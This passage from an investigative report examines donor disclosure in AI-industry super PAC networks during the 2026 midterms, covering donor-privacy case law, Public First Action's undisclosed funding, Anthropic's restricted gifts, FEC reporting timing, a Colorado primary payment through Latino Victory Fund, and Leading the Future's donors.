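Scott Walter, who testified against forced disclosure at the same hearing, drew a different lesson from Jealous's remark. He argued in Capital Research Center's *Highlights from Scott Walter’s Answers to Questions for the Record* (2021) that disclosure could disadvantage one side only if it harmed the people disclosed. That is a fair point, since nobody would need to talk about disarming if naming donors did them no harm. But losing a donor who wants to avoid embarrassment is very different from losing one who fears being attacked.

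### The right to give privately

The privacy defence is stronger because it doesn't depend on what other groups do. Public First Action did not offer it to Transformer. Lawyers, charities and advocacy groups have developed it over decades, mostly in disputes unrelated to AI.

The main legal source for the donor privacy argument is *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). During the campaign against segregation, Alabama demanded the names and addresses of all the NAACP's members in the state, supposedly to find out whether the organisation had broken a business registration law. The NAACP refused, and a state court held it in contempt. Members whose names had previously become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. The dispute took place amid a series of bombings and shootings aimed at Black leaders, churches and bus passengers.

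The Supreme Court sided with the NAACP. It reasoned that people who expect to suffer for joining a group will leave it or never join, so forcing the group to reveal its members can restrict their freedom of association even if membership is legal. It then decided that Alabama did not have a good enough reason for wanting the list.

The Supreme Court extended this protection well beyond groups under violent attack in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raised money there to give the state attorney general a list of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the lists confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online, and it seldom used them to investigate fraud. The Court struck down the requirement for all charities by six votes to three, without making each one prove that its donors were in danger. Justice Sonia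 Sotomayor argued in dissent that many donors had no reason to fear disclosure.

The groups supporting the challenge had little else in common. WORLD's *What's so dangerous about dark money?*, an opinion article in favour of private giving, quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's list of them, which includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the Zionist Organization of America and a public television station in Reno. Roberts called the deterrent effect they feared "real and pervasive". A donor may be comfortable with a cause and still not want an employer, a relative or a stranger to know about the donation.

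Walter, president of the conservative Capital Research Center, makes a similar moral case. He told the Senate it was "immoral for government to force" supporters of public causes to reveal themselves when others would use the information to harass them. Walter (2021), in *S. Walter Response to Sen. Whitehouse*, also appealed to religious and philosophical objections to publicising gifts. Those objections fit charity, where a secret donor gives up credit and takes nothing from anyone, better than elections, where a donor who secretly pays for an attack advertisement is trying to change how strangers vote.

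Walter's own work shows why people want donors' names. In the same answers to the Senate, he complained that a network of liberal nonprofits was so opaque that he could not say how much it had spent on influencing the courts. He could reply that he objects only to the government forcing disclosure, and that researchers may find out whatever they can, but he had still run into the same problem as a voter looking up Public First Action.

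### Why elections are different

Courts have treated election spending differently from other giving since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). In that case, the Supreme Court accepted that naming political donors would deter some people from giving and might expose a few to retaliation. It upheld disclosure anyway because disclosure helps voters judge candidates, discourages corruption and helps officials catch violations of other campaign-finance rules.

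*Citizens United* confirmed this in 2010. The plaintiff was itself a 501(c)(4) that wanted to avoid disclosure for ads promoting its film about Hillary Clinton. The justices upheld the disclosure rules even for those ads. They were concerned by reports of retaliation against donors to other causes, but noted that Citizens United had named its donors for years and could not point to any harassment.

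The Court left an exception for groups that can show a "reasonable probability" that naming donors would lead to "threats, harassment, or reprisals". Few have qualified. The Socialist Workers Party qualified in 1982, when it had about 60 members in Ohio. People had sent it hate mail and fired shots at one of its offices, and employers had dismissed 22 members within a year. The FEC renewed the party's federal exemption for decades, but did not extend it past 2016 after commissioners found that the harassment had decreased.

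Large, popular movements have had little success asking for the same exemption. Supporters of California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage told a federal court about vandalism, boycotts and death threats. The court refused to exempt them, partly because they had raised almost $30 million and won more than seven million votes, which made them very unlike a small, persecuted party. Public First Action would have great difficulty qualifying, since it had raised $80 million by June and Carson describes voters as "firmly pro-safeguards".

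*Bonta* did not overturn any of this. It concerned a state's demand for donor lists to help it supervise charities, not information for voters. In 2024 a federal appeals court declined to block an Alaska law that makes large donors to independent political groups report the "true source" of their money, so that an intermediary cannot hide the original giver. A similar federal law would probably have revealed at least some of the people behind the $5.5 million.

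Supporters of disclosure often make the same distinction between elections and other causes, and nobody in this dispute is asking for the names of people who give to a food bank. Graves, in *Senator Whitehouse’s Questions for Lisa Graves*, told the Senate that her organisation used "dark money" only for secret funding of large efforts to influence elections, judicial nominations, ballot measures or legislation, not for every undisclosed gift to a nonprofit.

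These cases decide what the government may force a group to reveal. Public First Action needs no exemption to keep its donors secret, and the courts cannot tell it what to disclose voluntarily. But the cases do suggest a sensible way to judge any donor's secrecy, by asking what would happen to that person if they were named.

Some of Public First Action's donors might have serious reasons to stay anonymous. An engineer could work for a company whose president funds Leading the Future, or a start-up founder might hope for investment from Andreessen Horowitz. Either could decide, without being threatened, that an open donation was unwise. But these are guesses, and the group has not told Transformer that any donor fears reprisal. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its companion pages name people at Google DeepMind and Meta among the super PACs' donors, which shows that some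 AI employees were willing to give openly, though the most frightened donors would never appear on such a list.

Physical safety is a better reason for caution about disclosure than it used to be. The Brennan Center (2026) warns that political harassment and violence are rising, and that the internet has made it easier to find information about individuals. It still wants every group that spends on elections to name its large donors. To reduce the danger, it would publish only details such as a donor's name, city, postal code and occupation, and keep home addresses private.

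Public First Action could adopt something similar for future donors without waiting for Congress, with exceptions for people who have a specific reason to fear harm. Past donors are a harder case, because they may have given on the understanding that nobody would find out, and publishing their names now would betray their trust. The group could still ask their permission. Donors can also come forward themselves, as Anthropic did when it announced its gift in February.

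## How much of the money came from donors who are not named

By 30 September 2026, Public First Action had given its three super PACs about $24.3 million, up from $5.5 million when Transformer wrote about it in April. The $24.3 million was more than four-fifths of what the super PACs had raised from outside their own network, and public records do not show who gave it to Public First Action.

### Where the $5.5 million figure comes from

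The super PACs' reports for January to March 2026 show six payments from Public First Action, which Citation Needed lists by date. The nonprofit made them all between 17 and 24 February: one each of $350,000, $500,000, $650,000 and $1 million, and two of $1.5 million. Of the $5.5 million total, Jobs and Democracy PAC received $2.65 million, Defending Our Values PAC $1.85 million and Public First PAC $1 million.

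Readers can check the last of these against Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which gives totals for April to June and for the year so far. Subtracting the first total from the second leaves $1,500,300 for the first quarter, made up of $1 million from the nonprofit, $500,000 from Michael Cohen and $300 in small gifts. Six people gave directly to the super PACs that quarter, contributing a little under $800,000 in total, so about seven of every eight donated dollars came through the nonprofit.

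Transformer ruled out Anthropic as the source because the terms of its gift to the nonprofit barred election spending, and a contribution to a federal super PAC is election spending by definition. If the nonprofit kept to those terms, all the money it gave the super PACs came from other donors.

This relies on both organisations' accounts, since neither appears to have published the gift agreement. But there are good reasons to believe them. Federal contractors may not give to super PACs, so if the ban covered Anthropic, breaking the terms of the gift could have put both organisations in legal trouble. Public First Action also had little need to break the terms, because Carson said in February that it had raised nearly $50 million, which would leave nearly $30 million without Anthropic's gift.

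The transfers began five days after Anthropic announced its donation, which might still look suspicious. The 3 March primaries in Texas and North Carolina offer an ordinary explanation, because the network was buying advertisements in both states.

Transformer was right to write "at least". The $5.5 million leaves out $50,000 that Public First Action gave Defending Our Values PAC in December 2025, which belonged in an earlier report. It also leaves out $3 million that the nonprofit sent to the same PAC on 16 April, because first-quarter reports stop at the end of March. The total was therefore more than $8.5 million when the article appeared a week later. The $5.5 million also excludes money that unnamed donors gave for the nonprofit's other work.

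### What Anthropic's gifts could pay for

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift on 12 February, it did not mention any restriction. It described Public First Action as a group that would educate the public about AI and promote safeguards. But it also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side, and said Public First Action was working to fill the gap. Reporters understandably took this to mean election advertising.

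The restriction that Transformer reported in April applied to federal elections. When Anthropic announced another $20 million on 21 July, it said that neither gift could be used to help or oppose federal, state or local candidates.

The July wording also covers races for state legislatures, which have passed several AI laws. Anthropic did not say whether the first gift had carried this broader restriction. It may have, because Transformer's question in April was about federal law and the company may have answered only that question.

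Under both versions, Public First Action could spend the money on research, polling, lobbying or advertisements about AI policy. One possible example is a project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and other conservatives, which Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. The terms seem to allow Anthropic's money to be used for a project like that, although neither organisation appears to have said that Anthropic's money paid for this one.

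The line between education and electioneering is not very clear in practice. Transformer pointed to an advertising campaign in which Public First Action told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. The advertisement praises Gottheimer but does not tell anyone to vote for him, so the tax authorities would not necessarily count it as political activity. Whether money given on the condition that it not be used to influence elections could pay for the advertisement depends on how Anthropic and Public First Action interpret their agreement.

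Some descriptions of the network omit the restriction. Citation Needed calls it "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic among the AI donors whose gifts to super PACs and dark money groups it calls "an open effort to elect candidates". Taken literally, Campaign Legal Center's description doesn't fit the terms of Anthropic's gifts, but it is easier to defend as a claim about what the gifts made possible.

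### Whether restricted money still helps in elections

A donor who pays for one part of a group's work frees the group's other money for the rest. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million that it can use for anything, and it plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $15 million for education only. The nonprofit can pay for the education work with that gift and keep its original $30 million, so it can spend more on elections even though none of the company's money goes to them.

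Nonprofits customarily keep election work below half of their spending, which strengthens the effect because spending a restricted gift on other work raises the dollar limit. The table shows the most that a nonprofit with $30 million of unrestricted money could spend on elections, assuming it spends all its money within one tax year.

| Extra gift | Total spending | Election limit if the gift is restricted | Election limit if the gift is unrestricted |
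|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | just under $15 million | just under $15 million |
| $20 million | $50 million | just under $25 million | just under $25 million |
| $40 million | $70 million | $30 million | just under $35 million |

With a gift of $20 million, the restriction does not change the limit, because the nonprofit must spend more than $25 million on other work either way and the restricted gift covers most of that. The restriction matters only when the gift is larger than the group's unrestricted money, as in the last row, because the group then runs out of money it may spend on elections.

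By Public First Action's own account, it had raised enough other money that a restriction on Anthropic's gifts would not matter. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic. If the other $60 million was unrestricted and belonged to the nonprofit, its limit without Anthropic would have been just under $30 million. Anthropic's two gifts together would raise that to just under $50 million, the same as if the company had attached no conditions.

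The nonprofit does not seem to have come close to the higher limit. Its known payments to super PACs total about $26.3 million, including $2 million for Latino Victory Fund. To keep those payments below half of its spending, it had to spend more than $26.3 million on other work. Anthropic's $40 million could cover all of that other work. Without Anthropic, the group could still have paid for both the super PACs and the other work from its other donors' $60 million, but it would have had only about $7 million to spare. So Anthropic's gifts probably made the election spending much easier to afford.

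This reasoning rests on the rules and the group's own figures, and it isn't evidence that anyone did anything wrong. Charities routinely accept restricted gifts, and the law does not forbid a group to spend its other money differently because of one. There is also no sign that Anthropic chose its terms to raise the limit. The ban on contributions by contractors would be enough reason for a company to keep its money out of federal elections.

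The argument also assumes that the nonprofit would have paid for some of the education work anyway. If a gift pays for a project that would not otherwise exist, it doesn't free any other money. The gift still raises the limit on election spending, but that helps only a group that was about to reach it. Outsiders don't know what Public First Action would have done without Anthropic's money.

Even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't account for the unnamed donors. It might justify calling Anthropic an indirect supporter of the election work, and voters can know that much because the company announced its gifts. But the money that reached the super PACs still came from other people or organisations.

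### The totals by 30 September

The nonprofit's transfers grew quickly after April. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second quarter. That was when the PAC spent most heavily on Alex Bores's primary in New York.

The nonprofit Public First Action had given Jobs and Democracy PAC $15.4 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's campaign-finance tracker (*Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026). The table combines this with the figures for the other two committees. Koltai used the FEC filings and reached the same amounts for Public First Action's contributions.

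| Super PAC | From Public First Action, January to March | From Public First Action, to 30 September | All receipts, to 30 September | Part of receipts that came from Public First PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $2.65 million | $15.40 million | $20.74 million | $4.05 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $1.85 million | $7.94 million | $8.41 million | $0.30 million |
| Public First PAC | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $4.91 million | none |
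| Total | $5.50 million | $24.34 million | $34.06 million | $4.35 million |

Public First Action provided $24.34 million of the $29.71 million that the super PACs raised, or 82 percent, not counting transfers between them. The super PACs' reported receipts add up to $34.06 million, but that total counts $4.35 million in transfers twice. For example, if someone gives $1 million to Public First PAC and it sends the money on to Jobs and Democracy PAC, both committees report receiving $1 million. Using the $34.06 million total would put Public First Action's share at about 71 percent, which is too low.

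Even this slightly understates the nonprofit's share of the donations. The donors on Jobs and Democracy PAC's list account for all but about $1 million of its receipts, and at least some of the remainder is probably a refund. The PAC's treasurer told the FEC in a letter, *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), that a vendor had fully refunded a digital advertising purchase. The PAC reported the refund on a line that counts towards total receipts, although it was not a donation. If the whole $1 million came from refunds, Public First Action provided 85 percent of the donations.

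The forms make the nonprofit's role easy to miss. Defending Our Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which runs to 3 June, shows contributions of only $461,000 for the year so far. The nonprofit's $4,866,483.90, more than nine-tenths of the PAC's money, is on a separate line for "other federal receipts", for which the form gives dividends and interest as examples. Public First PAC put its $1 million from the nonprofit on the same line.

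Like the Senate Leadership Fund, the super PACs close to House leaders depend much less on anonymous donors. Issue One calculated that anonymous money made up 22 percent of the $110 million that the Congressional Leadership Fund, which backs House Republicans, raised between January 2025 and March 2026. For House Majority PAC, its Democratic counterpart, the figure was 17 percent of $91 million. In dollars, though, the Congressional Leadership Fund's anonymous money came to about $24 million, almost exactly what Public First Action gave its super PACs.

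These totals may still rise. Transformer's tracker pages from the first two days of December showed no receipts after 30 September, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives 3 December as the deadline for the reports that follow the general election. A large late transfer looks unlikely, however, because each of the two committees that buy the advertisements had raised more by the end of September than it had reported spending on them by December. The spending figures are more current because super PACs have to report most independent expenditures within a day or two. The network's independent expenditures stood at about $26.4 million on 1 December.

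### The donors who are named

Individuals had given the three super PACs about $4.3 million by 30 September, and ten people provided nearly all of it. The table shows each person's total across the network.

| Donor | Employer listed in the filings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
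| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |
| Steven Adler | Clear-Eyed AI | $10,000 |

A handful of others gave $5,000 or less each, including one employee of OpenAI and another of Anthropic. Another political committee contributed $13,500.

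People who work at Anthropic gave about $3.4 million of their own money, or 78 percent of the total from named individuals. The restrictions on the company's gifts did not apply to these donations. Citation Needed groups donors by employer and shows $3,154,900 beside "Anthropic PBC". That figure is the sum of gifts from Amodei and five of his employees, though a reader could easily mistake it for a corporate contribution.

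Amodei's donation attracted the most attention because he runs Anthropic. Public First PAC filed the report that named him late on 15 July, and *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covered it the next day. Nobody outside the network could have reported a donation to the nonprofit in the same way, whatever its size, because the nonprofit does not name its donors.

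Most of the named money entered through Public First PAC, which then passed it to the committees that buy advertisements. Between 8 and 11 June, Lofgren, Leike, Joseph, Woolverton and Kravec gave it about $2.4 million. On 12 June it sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Public First PAC's own reports name its donors, so when it appears on another committee's donor list, readers can partly trace the money to the original givers. Public First PAC received nothing from the nonprofit in that quarter.

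These donors supplied about 15 percent of the network's donations. The filings don't indicate how many unnamed donors supplied the other $24.3 million. It could have come from two or three very rich people or from several hundred people.

### What the group says it has raised

Public First Action claims to have raised much more than any amount in the FEC filings. Carson claimed nearly $50 million in February, and Axios reported in mid-April that he said the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand. By the end of June, the group claimed a total of more than $80 million.

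The claims are at least consistent with one another. If the nonprofit still had $50 million in April after giving its super PACs more than $5.5 million, it must have raised over $55 million by then. Since $20 million of the June total came in the final ten days, the total before that surge was about $60 million. That would mean fundraising was fairly slow in the spring and sped up sharply around the New York primary, which is plausible. Axios reported that the group's organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending.

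This consistency doesn't confirm the figure, though, because the announcements do not make clear whether the $80 million was the nonprofit's money alone or also included gifts that people made directly to the super PACs. They also leave unclear whether "raised" meant only money already received or included pledges. A group trying to convince politicians that it can protect them has a reason to choose the largest number available.

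The nonprofit's tax return should eventually show how much it took in, but not who gave the money. If the nonprofit uses the calendar year, its 2026 return is due in May 2027, though it can request a six-month extension.

Until then, the filings can establish only a minimum. The nonprofit is known to have given super PACs $26.3 million, so if it followed Anthropic's restrictions, it received at least that much from other donors. If the $80 million claim is also accurate, donors other than Anthropic had provided roughly $60 million by June, of which about $4 million could be the named gifts to the super PACs. Subtracting those gifts and the $26.3 million leaves around $30 million or more from unnamed donors that no report so far shows going to a super PAC, and outsiders can't yet see what it paid for.

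## What voters could learn before they voted

Voters who see an election advertisement can usually tell straight away which group paid for it. The names of the group's funders come out later, often after the vote, and funders don't have to state on any federal form what they hope to gain.

The delay matters because the AI networks spent mainly in primaries. Sledge found that Public First's network and Leading the Future together spent $50.7 million on those races, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A donor list released in July came out well before the November election, but after the races that received most of the money.

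### The reporting calendar

An advertisement from a super PAC must say who paid for it. The super PAC must also report its independent expenditures within 48 hours once they reach $10,000 in a race, up to the 20th day before the election. After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours.

These rapid reports give the amount, the purpose, the company the super PAC paid, and the candidate it supported or opposed. The form has no space for donors. Readers may not learn much even from the company's name. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two of the rival network's super PACs concealed who made their advertisements.

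A super PAC names its donors in its regular reports, which it can file quarterly or monthly in an election year. Quarterly filers that spend money on a primary generally also have to file a report 12 days before the vote, but monthly filers don't.

| Source | When the public sees it | Group that paid | That group's donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on the advertisement | When it runs | Yes | No |
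| 48-hour or 24-hour report | Within one or two days | Yes | No |
| Pre-primary report, from quarterly filers | 12 days before the vote | Yes | Only gifts received at least 20 days before the vote |
| Quarterly report | 15 April, 15 July and 15 October | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly report | The 20th of the following month | Yes | Yes |

If the donor is a nonprofit, "yes" in the last column means only that readers can see the nonprofit's name. Super PACs also file reports around the November election and at the end of the year.

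In New York, which held its primary on 23 June, this calendar delayed the disclosure even of people who gave directly to a super PAC. Axios reported that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million from April to June and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then spending heavily for Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC's pre-primary report stopped at 3 June, and five of the large donors gave between 8 and 11 June. Public First PAC's report, filed under its registered name, Public First (2026), covered the whole quarter and came out on 15 July. New Yorkers therefore could not learn from federal filings before they voted that Dario Amodei had given $1 million, even though the committee he gave it to was required to name him.

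Super PACs also miss deadlines. On 1 July, FEC staff questioned Jobs and Democracy PAC about the timing of some 48-hour reports from the spring. In its reply of 5 August, the PAC did not dispute that the reports were late. Its treasurer, Jorge Badillo, wrote that the committee had reviewed its procedures and introduced new ones, involving staff and vendors, to get the information it needed promptly. He did not say how late the reports were or which races they concerned.

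The FEC had also asked why spending on the candidate Bob Brooks was missing from the expected part of the pre-primary report. Badillo blamed the FEC's filing software, which had put donated production work on a different line, and said a 24-hour report had disclosed the spending correctly.

These failures look fairly small. A 48-hour report covers advertising that runs at least 20 days before the vote, so a report filed a few days late may still be public before the vote. Viewers could also read the sponsor's name on the advertisement. But the rapid reports are the easiest way for reporters and rival campaigns to see how much a group is spending, and a late report gives them less time to respond.

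### The Colorado primary

On 30 June, Manny Rutinel won the Democratic primary for Colorado's 8th congressional district, beating Shannon Bird. In the state legislature, Rutinel had sponsored the Colorado AI Act, which the state later repealed and replaced after opposition from industry and the Trump administration. He had also sponsored an unsuccessful bill to protect whistleblowers at leading AI companies.

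The super PAC Latino Victory Fund began advertising in the race on 9 June. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed just before 1 a.m. the next day, lists $500,000 supporting Rutinel and $500,000 opposing Bird. All of the money went to a Maryland consulting firm for television and digital advertising and text messages. More advertisements on 16 June brought the total to $1 million for Rutinel and $1 million against Bird.

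Anyone who read that report knew who was paying for the advertisements, but not that Public First Action had given Latino Victory Fund $2 million. Neither group announced the payment before the primary, and Transformer revealed it the day after. On primary day, Public First Action was publicising the $80 million it said it had raised.

The advertisements did not suggest that an AI group was behind them either. Transformer found that those on Google and Meta were about immigration, prescription drug costs and voting rights. One attacked Bird over a vote on police cooperation with immigration authorities and called Rutinel "the proud son of a Latina immigrant". A reader commented under the article that the timing had hidden the source of the money and the content had hidden the motive.

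Latino Victory Fund's monthly report for April shows that it had raised only $363,456 so far in 2026 and had about $913,000 left. Its spending on the race exceeded that amount on the first day, so a careful reader of the filings might have suspected that it had a new donor. But the filings available in June did not show where the extra money came from.

The date of the payment determined when its source became public. Latino Victory Fund files monthly. If the money had arrived by the end of May, the report due on 20 June would have named Public First Action ten days before the primary. The payment was instead due to appear in the report for June, on 20 July, which means it arrived in June. If Latino Victory Fund had filed quarterly, it would have owed a pre-primary report on 18 June, covering money received up to 10 June. That report would probably have named Public First Action, since the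 first $1 million of advertising had already begun. Even these dates would have been late for some voters, because Colorado votes mostly by mail and sends out ballots about three weeks before primary day.

None of these reports would have revealed who gave the money to Public First Action.

### Was the payment meant for this race?

Rivera-Rodriguez, Public First Action's spokesperson, told Transformer that the group had not paid for any particular expenditures and that he expected Latino Victory Fund to report the money in its next FEC filing.

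The statement may well be accurate. Latino Victory Fund has existed since 2014. It endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, months before it bought any advertisements for him, so it did not need an AI group to choose its candidate.

Still, Latino Victory Fund spent on this race exactly what Public First Action had given it, and its spring records suggest that it could not have afforded the campaign otherwise. It is hard to believe that Public First Action had no idea how the money would be used. Rivera-Rodriguez denied paying for particular advertisements, but he did not claim that Public First Action had no idea, and his denial is compatible with it having expected the money to help Rutinel.

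Ports, the Campaign Legal Center lawyer, compared the arrangement to a "pop-up" super PAC. Political operatives set up such committees shortly before an election so that the first report naming their donors comes out after the vote. Latino Victory Fund was not a pop-up, but Ports thought the tactic fitted "that same mold" because its timing kept the payment hidden until after the election.

Public First Action could have had other reasons for using Latino Victory Fund. About 40 percent of the district's population is Latino, and a Latino organisation may persuade those voters better than an AI group could. Ports added that such groups can be better at getting supporters to the polls. The New York Times had also reported the week before that House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, was discouraging the largest AI groups from spending in the race because it expected a close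 contest for the seat in November. That would give Public First Action a reason to work through another group and to avoid publicising it.

All of these reasons except the last are compatible with a public announcement before the vote. Latino Victory Fund's endorsement would have meant just as much to Latino voters who knew that an AI policy group had helped pay for it, unless knowing made them trust it less, in which case they had an interest in knowing.

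The effect of the secrecy is harder to judge. Polls were mixed, but Rutinel had been the favourite on the prediction market Kalshi since December. His connections with people worried about AI were also public. His campaign received more than $250,000 from people who work at AI companies, including over $160,000 from Anthropic employees. You Can Push Back, which is funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and had helped Bores in New York, spent over $976,000 supporting Rutinel. In a June debate, Rutinel promised to stand up to AI companies.

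Voters could have discovered that Rutinel had support from this part of the AI world, but not that it had paid for a $2 million campaign in the name of Latino representation. Few voters read FEC filings, but a rival candidate's staff do, and Bird lost the chance to raise the funding as an issue before people voted.

### Wiener, Illinois and Kentucky

Earlier in 2026, Public First Action supported Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for the House, through another group's PAC, whose other funders included the technology investor Garry Tan. According to Transformer, that support became public well before election day. A group can therefore fund a partner's advertising without hiding it from voters, which makes the silence in Colorado harder to excuse as normal practice.

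The closest parallel to Colorado is Illinois, where a group aligned with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, sent $5.3 million through two PACs that described themselves as supporting women candidates and measures to make life more affordable. The source of the money became public only after the congressional primaries. Petry reports that the advertisements there were about subjects such as immigration and affordability, not Israel.

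In Kentucky, a new super PAC called Kentucky 4th PAC spent $6.5 million supporting Representative Thomas Massie in the last weeks before his primary, which he lost. Petry found that it had also timed its activity so that it did not have to name its donors until after the vote. The Intercept observed in May that AI and crypto groups were dividing their operations into Republican and Democratic branches rather than using pop-up super PACs as AIPAC did. The Colorado payment the following month had much the same effect as a pop-up super PAC, but without a new committee.

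Colorado is a milder case because the sums were smaller than in Illinois and Kentucky, and Latino Victory Fund had its own track record. But Public First Action campaigns for transparency, while AIPAC does not.

### Advertisements that do not mention AI

Even a voter who knows every donor may not know why each one gave. Koltai looked at this for the investigative group Bellingcat by analysing more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for or against midterm candidates. Koltai found the campaigns through searches, running from 1 January to 23 October, of Google's public archive of political advertisements, which lists who paid for each one. Koltai then used FEC filings to identify the larger organisations that had funded the sponsors.

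Koltai found that the two networks' advertisements often did not mention AI and that both networks changed their message to suit the audience. One of Leading the Future's super PACs praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA". Another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Advertisements from Public First's network could likewise sound friendly or hostile to Trump, depending on the audience. In Texas, the network's Republican super PAC backed Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic one backed Colin Allred.

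This method misses most television advertising, as well as post and text messages, because Google's archive contains only what sponsors buy through Google. An advertisement's text also cannot show whether a voter already knew where the candidate stood on AI. But other reporting is consistent with the findings. A June story carried by ArcaMax quotes an AI-funded advertisement that praised Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs".

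Voters think they are choosing someone on immigration or drug prices, while the winner learns that an AI group helped. This is a problem even though the ads have an innocent explanation. Advertisers talk about whatever moves voters, which for many people is the price of medicine. A group that wants more AI regulation can sincerely prefer Hoyle or Allred and still use the arguments most likely to help them win.

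Names like Jobs and Democracy PAC make this worse. A viewer would have to look up the committee, find Public First Action among its donors and then look up Public First Action's priorities, which are public. That is possible, but a lot to ask of someone who has just watched a short video about something else. Koltai made the connection for readers in a study, but it came out on 2 November, the day before the general election.

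### What would close the gaps

The simplest change would be for people who want to pay for election advertising to give directly to the super PACs, as the six donors Transformer mentioned in April did. But that would not have solved the problem in New York, where donors who gave in June stayed hidden until July. To fix that, the super PACs would also have to announce large gifts when they arrived, which no law prevents. A donor could still stay hidden by giving through a company or another nonprofit.

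Public First Action could instead keep its election money in a separate account, accept gifts to that account only from people who agreed to be named, and fund super PACs only from it. This would avoid having to trace gifts after they have been mixed together. But donors to the general fund would remain private, and their gifts could still free other money for elections. Outsiders would also have to trust the group not to move money between accounts.

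A separate account has no obvious advantage over direct giving. An account that raises money to influence federal elections would closely resemble a political committee, and the FEC might require it to register as one. A super PAC can already give to other super PACs, so the nonprofit does not need a separate account to support a group like Latino Victory Fund.

Public First Action could also publish the name of every future donor above some threshold whose gift it may use for elections. A threshold of $10,000 might be enough. Up to September, nearly all the money the network's super PACs received from named individuals came from ten people who each gave at least that much. If the nonprofit's donors are similar, a short list would account for most of its election money. The list would leave out small donors and anyone who divided a large gift among relatives or companies, and nobody outside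 the nonprofit could check that it was complete.

Publishing payments to other groups would be easier still, because it would not expose any donor. If Public First Action had announced its $2 million payment to Latino Victory Fund the day it was sent, Coloradans could have learned that an AI policy group was helping to pay for the advertisements. That was the most important fact for voters in that race, even without the names of the original donors. Since the Wiener payment was public in time, there seems to be no principled reason the group could not do this every time.

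These steps are voluntary, so a rival could decline to follow them, whereas the DISCLOSE Act would bind everyone. Recent versions would require a group that spends more than $10,000 on federal elections to report within 24 hours and to name donors of $10,000 or more. They would also cover money that one group sends to another for election work. Under such a law, the Colorado payment and the larger donors behind it would probably have been public well before 30 June.

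Even under the act, donors below the threshold would stay private, and so would those who forbid a group to use their gifts for elections, as Anthropic did. A donor might also give to one nonprofit for its general work and let that nonprofit fund another, which would make the donor's original purpose hard to prove. Enforcing the act would also require a working FEC.

The House has passed versions of the bill several times, but the Senate never has. Petry still listed it as a proposed reform in June 2026, along with the Honest Ads Act, which would extend campaign-finance rules to online political advertising. Any version that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

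In *The Politics of AI*, Bauer (2026) proposes a stronger ban on political spending by government contractors, which include AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Federal law has limited this spending since 1940, but Bauer calls the existing ban one "largely in name only" and thinks the Supreme Court would probably uphold a carefully written, stronger one. A stronger ban could keep more corporate money out of elections, but it would not by itself require Public First Action to name its donors, and donors without government contracts could still give.

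## Whether Leading the Future is more open

In April 2026, Transformer contrasted Public First Action with Leading the Future, which it said "fully discloses all of its donors". That is true of the main super PAC, but Leading the Future's network also includes a nonprofit with tens of millions of dollars from unnamed sources. The network's super PACs also pay nearly all their money to two new companies that a watchdog group calls shells.

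### The super PAC's donors

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers the period from its launch to the end of 2025 and lists every contribution. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August, and Perplex AI, a company connected to the AI search firm Perplexity, gave $100,000 the same day. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. These gifts total $50.1 million, and the super PAC's only other income that year was about $210,000 in bank interest.

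Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios. That brings the total from named donors to $75.1 million, which matches Citation Needed's figure.

Koltai puts the total at $125 million and attributes it to FEC filings, but that figure seems to count $50 million twice. The report for 2025 lists Andreessen Horowitz's $25 million gift both under the firm's name and as $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, to show whose money it was. The firm's second $25 million gift brought each founder's share to $25 million. Adding $50 million from the firm, $50 million from its founders and $25 million from the Brockmans gives $125 million, but the firm's and the founders' contributions are the same $50 million.

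The super PAC's bank balance also rules out the higher figure. Koltai found that the super PAC had paid out about $52 million, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) put the whole network's cash at $34 million in late October. Even if all that cash belonged to the main super PAC, it could have raised at most about $86 million.

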